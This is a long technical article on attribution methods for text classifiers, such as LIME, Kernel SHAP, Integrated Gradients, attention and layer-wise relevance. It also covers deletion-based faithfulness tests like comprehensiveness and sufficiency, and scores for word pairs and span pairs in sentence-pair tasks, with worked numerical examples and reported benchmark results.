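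LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject.

The method depends most on the bandwidth, which determines how much weight sentences with many words removed receive. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, a twenty-word sentence has a weight of 0.995 with one word removed, 0.50 with half removed, and 0.008 with only one word left. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

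The two-word review shows how this can happen. Suppose we fit the linear model to the log-odds of all four versions, using each version once. At the default bandwidth the empty input counts for almost nothing, and the scores are −3.5 and −1.0 to one decimal place, as in leave-one-out. With a very large bandwidth all four versions count equally, and the scores are −2.0 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. (LIME's random sampling wouldn't draw the four versions equally often, so the software would give somewhat different numbers.)

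Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of regression produce Shapley values for sentences of any length. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives a version with $m$ of the $n$ words present the weight

$$\pi = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{m}\,m\,(n-m)}$$

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the empty input and the full sentence, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. For a 19-word sentence, a version with one word present or one word missing has about 24,000 times the weight of a version with nine words present. LIME gives very little weight to a sentence with a single word left. This difference alone can change the sign of a score, and it may be why LIME and Kernel SHAP disagreed about "arc" in the film review at the start.

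Kernel SHAP is exact only if it includes all $2^n$ versions of an $n$-word sentence. In practice, users run it on a random sample of them, with the sample size limited by their compute. As with any computation of Shapley values, they must also choose how to represent absent words.

### Following the gradient

Gradient methods need less computation, but they require access to the model's internals. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the classifier for "I hate this so much!"). The gradient gives, for each of these numbers, the rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly. Software computes all these rates together by running the model forward once and then working backwards from the output, so the number of runs does not grow with the length of the sentence.

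Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the number it belongs to and adds up the products for the token:

$$a_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

where $e_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. Ancona and colleagues explain the multiplication with a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, which is useful to know when deciding where to put the next pound. But if the person has put 1,000 pounds into the first and 10 into the second (amounts chosen for illustration), the first accounts for 1,050 pounds of the total and the second for 100.

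To apply gradients to the two-word review, we need outputs for words that are only partly there. Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of "not" and "good", from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and suppose that the classifier computes

$$f(u,v) = -0.5u + 2v - 3uv$$

This function reproduces all four outputs in the table. With both words at full strength, its rates of change are −0.5 − 3 = −3.5 for "not" and 2 − 3 = −1.0 for "good", the same as the leave-one-out scores. They match because the function changes at a constant rate as one word's strength is reduced. In a real network the rate varies, so gradient times input may poorly predict the effect of deleting the word.

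The gradient is sometimes a very poor guide to how much an input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it is responsible for the entire output.

Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. The user chooses a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

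$$a_{ik} = (x_{ik}-x'_{ik})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{ik}}\,d\alpha$$

Both words in the review increase in strength together, and at strength $\alpha$ the rate for "good" is $2 - 3\alpha$. This rate falls from 2 to −1, reaching zero at two-thirds strength, and averages 0.5. The rate for "not" is $-0.5 - 3\alpha$, which averages −2.0.

These scores add up to −1.5, the difference between the outputs for the review and for the baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that Integrated Gradients always has it. Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, each of which needs one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the difference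 in outputs, there were too few steps. But a correct sum doesn't show that the scores are divided correctly among the words, because many other sets of scores have the same sum.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values match here, but they often differ. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The first input is always the smaller along that line, so it receives all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders of changing the inputs from 0 to their actual values. In either order, the output rises only when the last input is changed, so the two inputs share the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

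The choice of baseline input can greatly affect the scores. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural embedding for a word with no importance, although no real text produces an all-zero input. Other researchers use the average embedding or a row of mask markers. If the classifier in the example gave log-odds of 1 to two mask markers, the scores for "not good" would have to sum to −2.5 instead of −1.5.

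Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the output for the baseline is close to zero. This makes sense for log-odds, where zero means that "positive" and "negative" are equally likely. If the output is the probability of "positive", a value near zero is a confident "negative", and a neutral baseline should give about 0.5.

### Attention weights

BERT and similar models compute attention weights whenever they process a sentence, so using the weights as scores takes a single run and no extra calculation. In each layer, a token's new vector is partly a weighted average of the vectors of all the tokens. The attention weights are the weights in that average, and they are positive and add up to 1. The common version of BERT computes 144 sets of weights, 12 in each of 12 layers, so the user has to decide which sets to use and how to combine them.

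Li and colleagues consider attention important for explaining models on tasks such as translation, where words of the output correspond to words of the input, as a sentiment label does not. Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention is only one of several routes by which a token can influence the output. They had recurrent networks in mind, but transformers such as BERT also have other routes, including connections that carry a token's vector past the attention step.

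Attention weights are also hard to interpret in a review like "not good". Because the layers mix information from different tokens, a large weight on the position of "good" doesn't tell us which word mattered. A weight measures how much of a vector enters the average, which may have little to do with the vector's effect on the label. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word supports or opposes the label "positive". Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) note in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that several studies had questioned the faithfulness of attention. The model that hid its use of gender is also a reason to question it.

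### Tracing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands the score back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ji}$ is what unit $i$ sent to it, $z_j$ is the total unit $j$ received, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 4 received 3 from one unit and −1 from another, a total of 2. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the first gets 4 × 3/2 = 6 and the second gets −2. If the amounts were 3 and −2.9, the total would be only 0.1 and the shares would be 120 and −116. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 halves the shares to 60 and −58, but it also loses half the relevance, since they now add up to 2 instead of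 4.

DeepLIFT works similarly but divides up differences from a baseline input. Both methods need about one forward and one backward pass, and DeepLIFT needs another pass for the baseline. Ancona and colleagues show that both are variants of gradient times input that replace the gradient at each nonlinear step with another quantity. Their proof covers networks without multiplication between units, and they found that DeepLIFT gave meaningless results on networks that have it. A transformer multiplies its attention weights by vectors that also depend on the input, so applying these methods to BERT requires an additional rule for that step, and the choice of propagation rules matters most.

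Sundararajan and colleagues criticize these methods because they can give different attributions to two networks that have the same output for every input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also treats identical attributions for such networks as a basic requirement. But this requirement conflicts with Lyu and colleagues' example of two sorting algorithms, since networks that reach the same output in different ways may need different explanations. The requirement is easier to defend for a method that is only meant to describe how the output depends on the input.

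*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) works forwards instead, tracking each token's contribution from the start. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at the position of "good" soon becomes a mixture of information from several tokens. DecompX stores it as a sum of separate vectors, one for what came from "good", one for what came from "not", and so on, and passes these through the layers without merging them. The classifier head then turns each one into a positive or negative contribution to the prediction of a particular class.

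The method doesn't need repeated runs on altered text, but it has to carry many more vectors through the network. With eight tokens, each layer holds 64 vectors instead of eight. The method also needs a rule for the nonlinear steps, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. Different rules would give different scores.

### Explaining a probability or a logit

Every method so far except attention can explain the log-odds, a single logit or a probability. As with deleting a word, the scores are tiny on the probability scale when the model is nearly certain. The gradient of a probability $p$ is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $p(1-p)$. For "I hate this so much!", where $p$ is about 0.9995, this factor is about 0.0005, so gradient-times-input scores are about 1,800 times smaller for the probability than for the log-odds.

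If every score shrinks by the same factor, the order of the words stays the same. Methods that average over many versions of the sentence have a worse problem, because the factor differs from one version to another. Suppose that "not good" appears in a longer, enthusiastic review whose other words always stay in place and add 6 to the log-odds:

| Words present besides the rest | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
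|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0.9975 |
| "not" | 5.5 | 0.9959 |
| "good" | 8 | 0.9997 |
| "not good" | 4.5 | 0.9890 |

For the log-odds, the Shapley values are still −2.0 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". For the probability, they are −0.0061 and −0.0024, so the score for "good" is now negative. Adding "good" to the review without "not" raises the log-odds by 2 but the probability by only 0.0021, because the probability was already close to 1. Adding it after "not" lowers the log-odds by only 1 but the probability by 0.0069.

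*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions, as an argument for probabilities, that a single logit contains no information about the other classes. A word that raises the logits for "positive" and "negative" by the same amount would look important in an explanation of either logit, although it has no effect on the prediction. With two classes, the log-odds avoid both problems.

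Attribution methods can also explain the model's loss, which measures its error against the correct label. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares this with explaining the score of the predicted class. The two concern different classes when the prediction is wrong. Li and colleagues' score for "skip" is closer to an explanation of the loss, since it shows that the word counted against the correct label.

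### From embeddings to tokens to words

Gradient-based methods produce a number for each dimension of a token's embedding, and these several hundred numbers have to be reduced to one score. Gradient times input multiplies each number by the matching embedding value and adds up the products, which keeps the sign. A common alternative skips the multiplication and takes the length of the gradient, $\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$, where $g_k$ is its $k$-th entry. The length is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token raises or lowers it.

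Gradient length and gradient times input can disagree completely. If a token's embedding is (1, 1) and its gradient is (2, −2), gradient times input gives 2 − 2 = 0, while the gradient's length is about 2.8. Bastings and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence in which "eastwood" has the highest score of all the tokens by gradient length and the lowest by gradient times input. LIME also ranks it last, and Integrated Gradients ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of relying on actors' names could not tell from these conflicting scores whether it did.

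Token scores must then be combined into word scores. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "lackadaisical" into four pieces with scores of −0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and keeps "dull" as one token with a score of −0.8. Summing the pieces gives "lackadaisical" a score of −1.2, which makes it the more negative word. Averaging them gives −0.3 and taking the strongest gives −0.6, so under either method "dull" is more negative. Summing is the natural choice for a method with completeness, such as Integrated Gradients, because the word scores then add up to the same total as the token scores. Gradient lengths can't cancel out, so summing them favours words that the tokenizer splits.

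The markers at the beginning and end of the input also receive scores, so omitting them from a figure can hide part of the total. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided this in their translation example by leaving the markers unchanged in the baseline input, because a token that is the same in the baseline and the actual input always scores zero.

Leave-one-out and LIME can remove whole words, so they need not combine the scores of word pieces. But LIME gives all occurrences of a word the same score, so in "not good, but not boring" it would not distinguish the "not" that makes a complaint from the one that softens it.

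Bastings and colleagues had to test six versions of the plain gradient (two outputs × three ways of reducing the embedding) and eight versions of Integrated Gradients (two outputs × two baseline inputs × two step counts). A result for "Integrated Gradients on SST-2" is therefore hard to interpret or repeat unless the paper states the output, the baseline input and the number of steps.

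## Testing an attribution by deleting words

Deletion tests need only the model and a ranking of the words, so they can compare any of the methods, including gradients, Shapley values and LIME.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven English datasets for testing explanations, proposed two measures that many later studies adopted. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full input $x$, and let $T$ be the words that the attribution ranks highest. Then

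$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T)$$

where $x \setminus T$ is the input without the top words and $p(T)$ is the probability when only the top words remain. The class stays the same throughout, even if the model would now predict another.

Comprehensiveness measures whether the top words include everything the prediction depends on. If they do, deleting them should make the model much less confident, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency measures whether the top words are enough for the prediction on their own. If they are, deleting all the other words should hardly lower the probability, so a lower score is better.

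One measure is not enough, because words can be redundant. Suppose a classifier gives "dull and tedious" a probability of 0.97 for "negative", 0.95 without "dull", and 0.94 for "dull" alone (invented numbers). If "dull" is the only top word, sufficiency is an excellent 0.03, but comprehensiveness is a poor 0.02 because "tedious" keeps the probability high. Both results are accurate, since "dull" is enough for the prediction but not necessary for it.

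DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that these metrics are the best possible, and they say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. Later researchers have found serious problems with both metrics and proposed fixes.

### Order without sign or size

Given the two-word review "not good", the classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.818. Without "not" the probability falls to 0.119, and without "good" it falls to 0.622. An attribution that ranks "not" first therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.818 − 0.119 = 0.698 and a sufficiency of 0.818 − 0.622 = 0.195, both calculated from unrounded probabilities.

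The earlier scores were for "positive", so their signs flip for "negative". Leave-one-out gives "not" 3.5 and "good" 1.0, and Shapley values give them 2.0 and −0.5. The two methods still disagree about the sign of "good", but both rank "not" first, so they get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An attribution that gave "not" a score of 1,000 and "good" a score of −1,000 would too.

This kind of deletion test depends only on how the attribution ranks the words. It can't show whether a heat map should colour "good" as evidence for or against the label "negative", or whether "not" matters twice or a hundred times as much as "good".

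The sign of a score can affect the order in which words are deleted. If a negative review contains the word "charming", a method might give that word a large negative score for the class "negative". Ranking by signed score puts "charming" last. Ranking by absolute size could put it first, and deleting it would probably make the model more confident of "negative", which gives a comprehensiveness below zero. Methods that never produce negative scores, such as the length of the gradient, can also put "charming" first, whichever ranking the user chooses. Researchers comparing methods need to say which ranking they used.

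### Several cut-offs, curves and flipped labels

In a longer sentence, someone has to decide how many words count as the top ones. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on a single number by averaging over several. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the cut-offs as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. For comprehensiveness the average is

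$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \bigl[p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k)\bigr]$$

where $K$ is the set of cut-offs and $T_k$ contains the top words at cut-off $k$. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The average for sufficiency replaces $p(x \setminus T_k)$ with $p(T_k)$.

The measure was used earlier in image classification. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes a test on 5,040 images that replaced small squares of pixels with random values, starting with the squares that an explanation method ranked highest. The reasoning was that a square is relevant if arbitrary replacements lower the classifier's score, not just one particular replacement.

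In a short text, different percentage cut-offs can select the same number of words. In a film review of 774 tokens, the average length in one of ERASER's datasets, 1% is about eight tokens. In a 19-word sentence from SST-2, both 1% and 5% round up to one word, and the other cut-offs come to two, four and ten words. If the average counts the one-word result twice, it gives the top-ranked word extra weight.

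Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removes such repeats. He also computes comprehensiveness in log-odds, so that the effect of a deletion is still visible when the model is very confident. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so he clips probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. With three classes, he uses the log-odds of the predicted class against the other two combined.

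Deletion and insertion curves don't need cut-offs. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes the words one at a time, highest rank first, and records the probability of the original class after each step until no words are left. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with an empty input and adds the words in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early and a larger area is better.

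Decision-flip metrics use the predicted label instead of its probability. For one such metric, the researcher again removes words in order of rank and records the fraction removed when the label changes. If the label never changes, the fraction is 1. A stricter version removes only the top-ranked word and scores 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not.

For "not good", the tests give these results. The random column is the average of the two possible orders:

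| Test | Better | "not" first | "good" first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, one word removed | Higher | 0.698 | 0.195 | 0.447 |
| Sufficiency, one word kept | Lower | 0.195 | 0.698 | 0.447 |
| Comprehensiveness in log-odds | Higher | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
| Area under the deletion curve | Lower | 0.389 | 0.641 | 0.515 |
| Area under the insertion curve | Higher | 0.641 | 0.389 | 0.515 |
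| Fraction removed before the label flips | Lower | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

(The areas assume straight lines between the steps. The classifier gives an empty input a probability of 0.5, so the deletion curve for "not" first drops from 0.818 to 0.119 and then rises again.)

The log-odds entries of 3.5 and 1.0 are the leave-one-out scores, since the entries and the scores measure the same change. When a test removes a single word, no ranking can beat leave-one-out if the test and leave-one-out use the same output and remove words in the same way. Other methods can do better only at the larger cut-offs, where combinations of words matter.

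### What a random ranking scores

A random ranking of the words in this review would achieve a comprehensiveness of 0.447, a score that might look good in a paper. Deleting words at random also removes important ones, especially from short inputs. A deletion score therefore means little without the score of a random ranking on the same model and data. The 2015 image study already included a random ranking.

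Chan and colleagues used random rankings to test the metrics themselves. They fine-tuned BERT on the 6,920 full training sentences of SST-2 and drew 8,000 examples from the test set. For each they produced one attribution with a randomly chosen real method and another by giving every token a random score. Then they counted how often each metric preferred the real one:

| Metric | Preferred the real attribution | Average model runs per sentence |
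|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 75.9% | 20.3 |
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0% | 5 |
| Correlation | 65.5% | 20.3 |
| Fraction of tokens before a flip | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Flip after removing the top token | 14.8% | 1 |

Monotonicity and correlation compare the scores with the model's probabilities as tokens are added or removed, so they depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Both need one model run per token, so Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead.

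In the top-token test, removing one token rarely changes the label, so the real and random attributions usually both score 0. A tie counts as a failure, so the 14.8% does not mean that the test favours random attributions. In the fraction-of-tokens test, deleting words from a negative review may never flip the label, even with a good ranking, if the model already predicts "negative" for an empty input.

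Even on comprehensiveness, the random scores beat the real method's in about a quarter of the comparisons. Some of those results may have been right, since a real method can do badly on a particular sentence and random scores can be good by chance. But a deletion score for one sentence is weak evidence, so researchers need to average over many sentences.

The metrics can also contradict each other. Chan and colleagues compared four attributions for a small convolutional network on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Leave-one-out ranked best and LIME worst on sufficiency, but the two swapped places on the fraction of tokens deleted before the prediction flipped.

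### Five rankings compared in 2026

Delaunay's audit provides more recent results on "decision models", classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed list of options in a single run instead of generating text. TypeSafe AI introduced the first, Jev, in September 2026, and other companies soon released similar models that anyone can download. Delaunay ran his main deletion tests on the smallest model in his audit, Together AI's Tev1-0.8B, which has about eight times as many parameters as BERT.

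The 100 test inputs came from two sources. One was e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. The other was a set of artificial notes about emergency patients, which the model had to sort by urgency. The model answered a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question about each input.

Delaunay compared leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP that explains the log-odds instead of the probability, and a random ranking. LIME and both versions of Kernel SHAP used up to 512 altered versions of each input. On the multiple-choice question for e-SNLI, where the tests deleted words outright, the averages were:

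| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness in log-odds | Sufficiency | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 4.138 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 4.803 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 4.709 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| Kernel SHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 4.927 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 |
| Random | 0.195 | 1.496 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

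All four methods score far better than the random ranking on every test, so they do find words that affect this model's output. The best method depends on the test. Kernel SHAP on log-odds has the highest comprehensiveness, ordinary Kernel SHAP has the best sufficiency, and leave-one-out has the best insertion area even though its comprehensiveness is the lowest of the four.

The winner also changes with the data and the question. These are the comprehensiveness scores, on the probability scale, for all four combinations:

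| Ranking | e-SNLI, multiple choice | e-SNLI, yes or no | Patient notes, multiple choice | Patient notes, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.382 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 0.422 |
| Kernel SHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.497 | 0.446 | 0.445 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.056 | 0.052 |

LIME does best in three of the four columns. Random rankings score much lower on the patient notes, probably because the notes are longer and have more filler, so a random deletion is less likely to remove a decisive word. A comprehensiveness of 0.2 would be no better than chance on e-SNLI but well above it on the notes.

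Sufficiency on the notes was unexpectedly negative for both versions of Kernel SHAP. On the yes-or-no question, the log-odds version scored −0.124, meaning the model was more confident when given only the top words than when given the whole note. Delaunay attributes this to the neutral and distracting sentences in the full notes.

### What a small lead establishes

On the e-SNLI multiple-choice question, Kernel SHAP on log-odds beat ordinary Kernel SHAP, 0.664 to 0.658. That lead of 0.006 is only about 1% of the gap between the higher score and the random ranking's score, so it gives little reason to expect the same order on other inputs.

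Sampling error alone could produce a lead of 0.006. Suppose the difference between the two methods varied across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure). The average difference over 100 inputs would then have a standard error of 0.01, which is larger than the lead. Detecting a true difference of 0.006 with reasonable confidence would take more than 1,000 inputs.

The random sampling in LIME and Kernel SHAP adds more uncertainty. On ten inputs, Delaunay compared rankings from 512 samples with those from 1,024. For the multiple-choice question, the rank correlation was 0.86 for Kernel SHAP on log-odds, 0.84 for ordinary Kernel SHAP and 0.79 for LIME. If a method's ranking changes this much with more samples, the method could easily gain or lose a few thousandths on a second run.

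How the test removes words matters more than the choice between the two versions. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask marker instead of deleting them, the winner's comprehensiveness fell from 0.664 to 0.598, a drop eleven times the size of its lead. LIME and ordinary Kernel SHAP swapped ranks. The random ranking's score rose from 0.195 to 0.297, which suggests that the markers disturbed the model wherever they appeared.

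Delaunay's significance tests fit this reading. Across four models, he found no reliable difference between the two versions of Kernel SHAP when the effect was measured in probability (adjusted p = 0.606). When it was measured in log-odds, the log-odds version did better (adjusted p = 0.004). The second result is limited in generality because the test uses the same scale that the log-odds version explains. For Tev1-0.8B, the log-odds version had the higher log-odds comprehensiveness in only two of the four combinations of data and question.

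Larger differences can still be reliable despite these doubts. Kernel SHAP on log-odds beat leave-one-out by 0.073 on the e-SNLI multiple-choice question and also scored higher in the other three combinations. The adjusted p-value for this comparison was about 0.000007 when Delaunay counted each of the 100 inputs once. Since no method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes a single word, its lower score must come from the larger cut-offs. Leave-one-out measures each word with all the others present, so it can underrate words that provide the same evidence, such as "dull" and "tedious".

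Researchers also use these metrics to compare models, which requires interpreting the scores differently. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports results for RoBERTa classifiers that sort bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. It expresses both measures as percentages of the model's original probability. Ordinary training gave a comprehensiveness of 56.7% and a sufficiency of 35.9%. Training that also rewarded the model for relying on words chosen by other attribution methods gave 68.2% and 24.0%.

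The model changed in this experiment, so the improvement doesn't show that any attribution method became more accurate. A model that reacted more strongly to every deletion would also have higher comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency would probably get worse, because that test deletes words too. Sufficiency improved, so the likelier explanation is that the new model depends more on a few words. A random ranking for each model would have made this easier to check, but the results tables don't include one.

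### Software that runs the tests

Cut-offs, replacements and output scales all affect the scores, so teams that write their own tests may get results that are hard to compare. Several software packages now offer ready-made tests. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package that runs eight attribution methods on a text classifier and scores them on the same inputs. The methods include LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two based on Shapley values. An older package for language models, ferret, supports five methods. Captum implements 22 methods but only two evaluation metrics.

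EvalxNLP comes with three datasets on film reviews, hate speech and entailment (e-SNLI). None of the four GLUE tasks is among them, but users can add other classification datasets. The package also measures how well attributions agree with human rationales and how strongly they concentrate on a few words.

To measure faithfulness, Dhaini and colleagues use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because they consider the results of removing whole tokens inaccurate. The soft versions randomly blank out part of each token's representation, and the token's attribution score determines how much. The size of a score can therefore matter as well as its rank. EvalxNLP, their package, also includes two measures based on the curve of the model's performance as it loses its top-ranked tokens. Comprehensiveness in EvalxNLP is therefore a different quantity from comprehensiveness in ERASER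 or Delaunay's audit, although higher is better in all three.

Dhaini and colleagues tried the package on a multilingual version of RoBERTa and 2,000 film reviews. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, especially on the soft measures. SHAP agreed best with the human rationales, and Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations. Dhaini and colleagues advise users to decide which property matters most for their purpose before choosing a method.

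## Explaining a decision about two sentences

Most attribution methods treat a sentence pair much like a single sentence. The software joins the two texts into one input, and every word gets a score. But someone justifying a "contradiction" label usually points to a conflict between part of the premise and part of the hypothesis, and separate word scores do not show which words conflict. MultiNLI also has three classes, so a word can be decisive for choosing between two of them and irrelevant to choosing between another two.

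### When the reason is a pair of words

Take the premise "The shop is open" and the hypothesis "The shop is closed". Suppose that two classifiers give these log-odds of "contradiction" (the numbers are invented):

| Words present besides the rest | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "open" | 0 | 2 |
| "closed" | 0 | 2 |
| "open" and "closed" | 4 | 4 |

Classifier A responds only when both words are present, as it should if it compares them. Classifier B adds 2 for each word, whatever the other sentence contains, so it would lean towards "contradiction" even if the premise were "The shop is shut".

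The Shapley values are 2 for "open" and 2 for "closed" in both classifiers, so they don't show how the classifiers differ. Leave-one-out gives 4 for each word in A and 2 for each word in B, but someone who sees only A's scores can't tell whether the model compares the words or treats them as two strong separate cues.

A score for the pair can tell them apart. Take the output with both words, subtract the output with each word alone, and add back the output with neither:

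$$I_{ij} = f(\text{both}) - f(i) - f(j) + f(\text{neither})$$

For A this is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, and for B it is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The drawback is the number of pairs, since a premise of 22 words and a hypothesis of 10 have 32 word scores but 220 scores for pairs that link the two sentences.

In her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes between explanations that score single tokens, those that score pairs of tokens, and those that score pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words). Her example is a claim about the Rodney King riots that a model checks against evidence. The highest-scoring single tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A token pair might link "USA" to "California", which is still hard to interpret. A span pair might link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which a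 reader can follow.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared all three kinds of explanation. They obtained the scores for token pairs by extending familiar methods:

- Bivariate Shapley computes the Shapley value of one token using only those versions of the input that contain the other token, does the same the other way round, and averages the two results.
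- The attention method averages the attention weights between the two tokens, using one attention head in the last layer.
- Layer-wise Attention Attribution applies a calculation like Integrated Gradients to the attention links between tokens, then combines the layers.

Some of these scores do not measure interaction as the formula above defines it. In the shop example, Bivariate Shapley gives the pair a score of 2 for classifier A and 1 for classifier B, although B never compares the words. A positive score can mean only that each word matters while the other is present.

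The method for finding spans comes from *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023). It treats tokens as points in a network and each pair score as the strength of the link between two tokens. The standard Louvain community detection algorithm then looks for groups of tokens with strong links inside the group and weak links outside it. Neighbouring tokens from the same group form a span in each sentence, and the span pair's score is the average of its token pair scores. The paper reports only "modest success", partly because a span may start or stop in the middle of a phrase.

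### Removing the same number of words

The top-ranked item is one token in the first kind of explanation, two tokens in a token-pair explanation, and usually more in a span-pair explanation. If a deletion test removed only the top item, deleting span pairs would change the model's output more just because it would remove more text.

Sun and her co-authors therefore let the span explanation set the number. For an input $x$, let $T_{\text{span}}(x,k)$ be the set of distinct tokens in its top $k$ span pairs. Every explanation of that input then has to remove

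$$\theta_{x,k} = |T_{\text{span}}(x,k)|$$

tokens. If the top three span pairs contain nine distinct tokens, the single-token explanation removes its nine highest-ranked tokens, and the token-pair explanation works down its list until its pairs also contain nine. A random baseline removes the average number. The count varies between inputs, but for any one input it is the same for all three explanations.

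Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and BART, on SNLI (the entailment dataset behind e-SNLI) and FEVER (a fact-checking dataset). They replaced tokens with a mask marker instead of deleting them, and recorded whether the predicted label changed, not how far its probability fell. They computed scores in three ways (Shapley, attention and Integrated Gradients) for each model on each dataset, which gave 12 comparisons.

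Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of these twelve cases, and token pairs in the other five. Span pairs never scored best, as one would expect if some of their nine tokens serve only to make the phrase readable. They still beat the random baseline every time, while token pairs based on Integrated Gradients mostly fell below it.

Span pairs ranked best for sufficiency in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. This result is harder to trust because the paper's chart captions contradict its formula. The formula counts how often the label stays the same when only the top tokens remain, so higher should be better, but the captions say lower is better.

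The equal count also ignores whether the model compared the two words in a pair, which is what distinguishes a pair explanation. The test treats each pair as a list of tokens and masks them together. Removing both "open" and "closed" lowers the log-odds by 4 in both classifier A and classifier B, so the test would give the pair the same credit either way. Detecting a comparison would also require masking each word separately.

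A comparison with human annotations does check the pairing. For a sample of SNLI examples, annotators had marked which spans in the premise and hypothesis relate to each other. These are the agreement scores for BERT, in per cent:

| Explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Token pairs, scored as separate tokens | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
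| Span pairs, scored as separate tokens | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| Token pairs, scored as pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| Span pairs, scored as pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |

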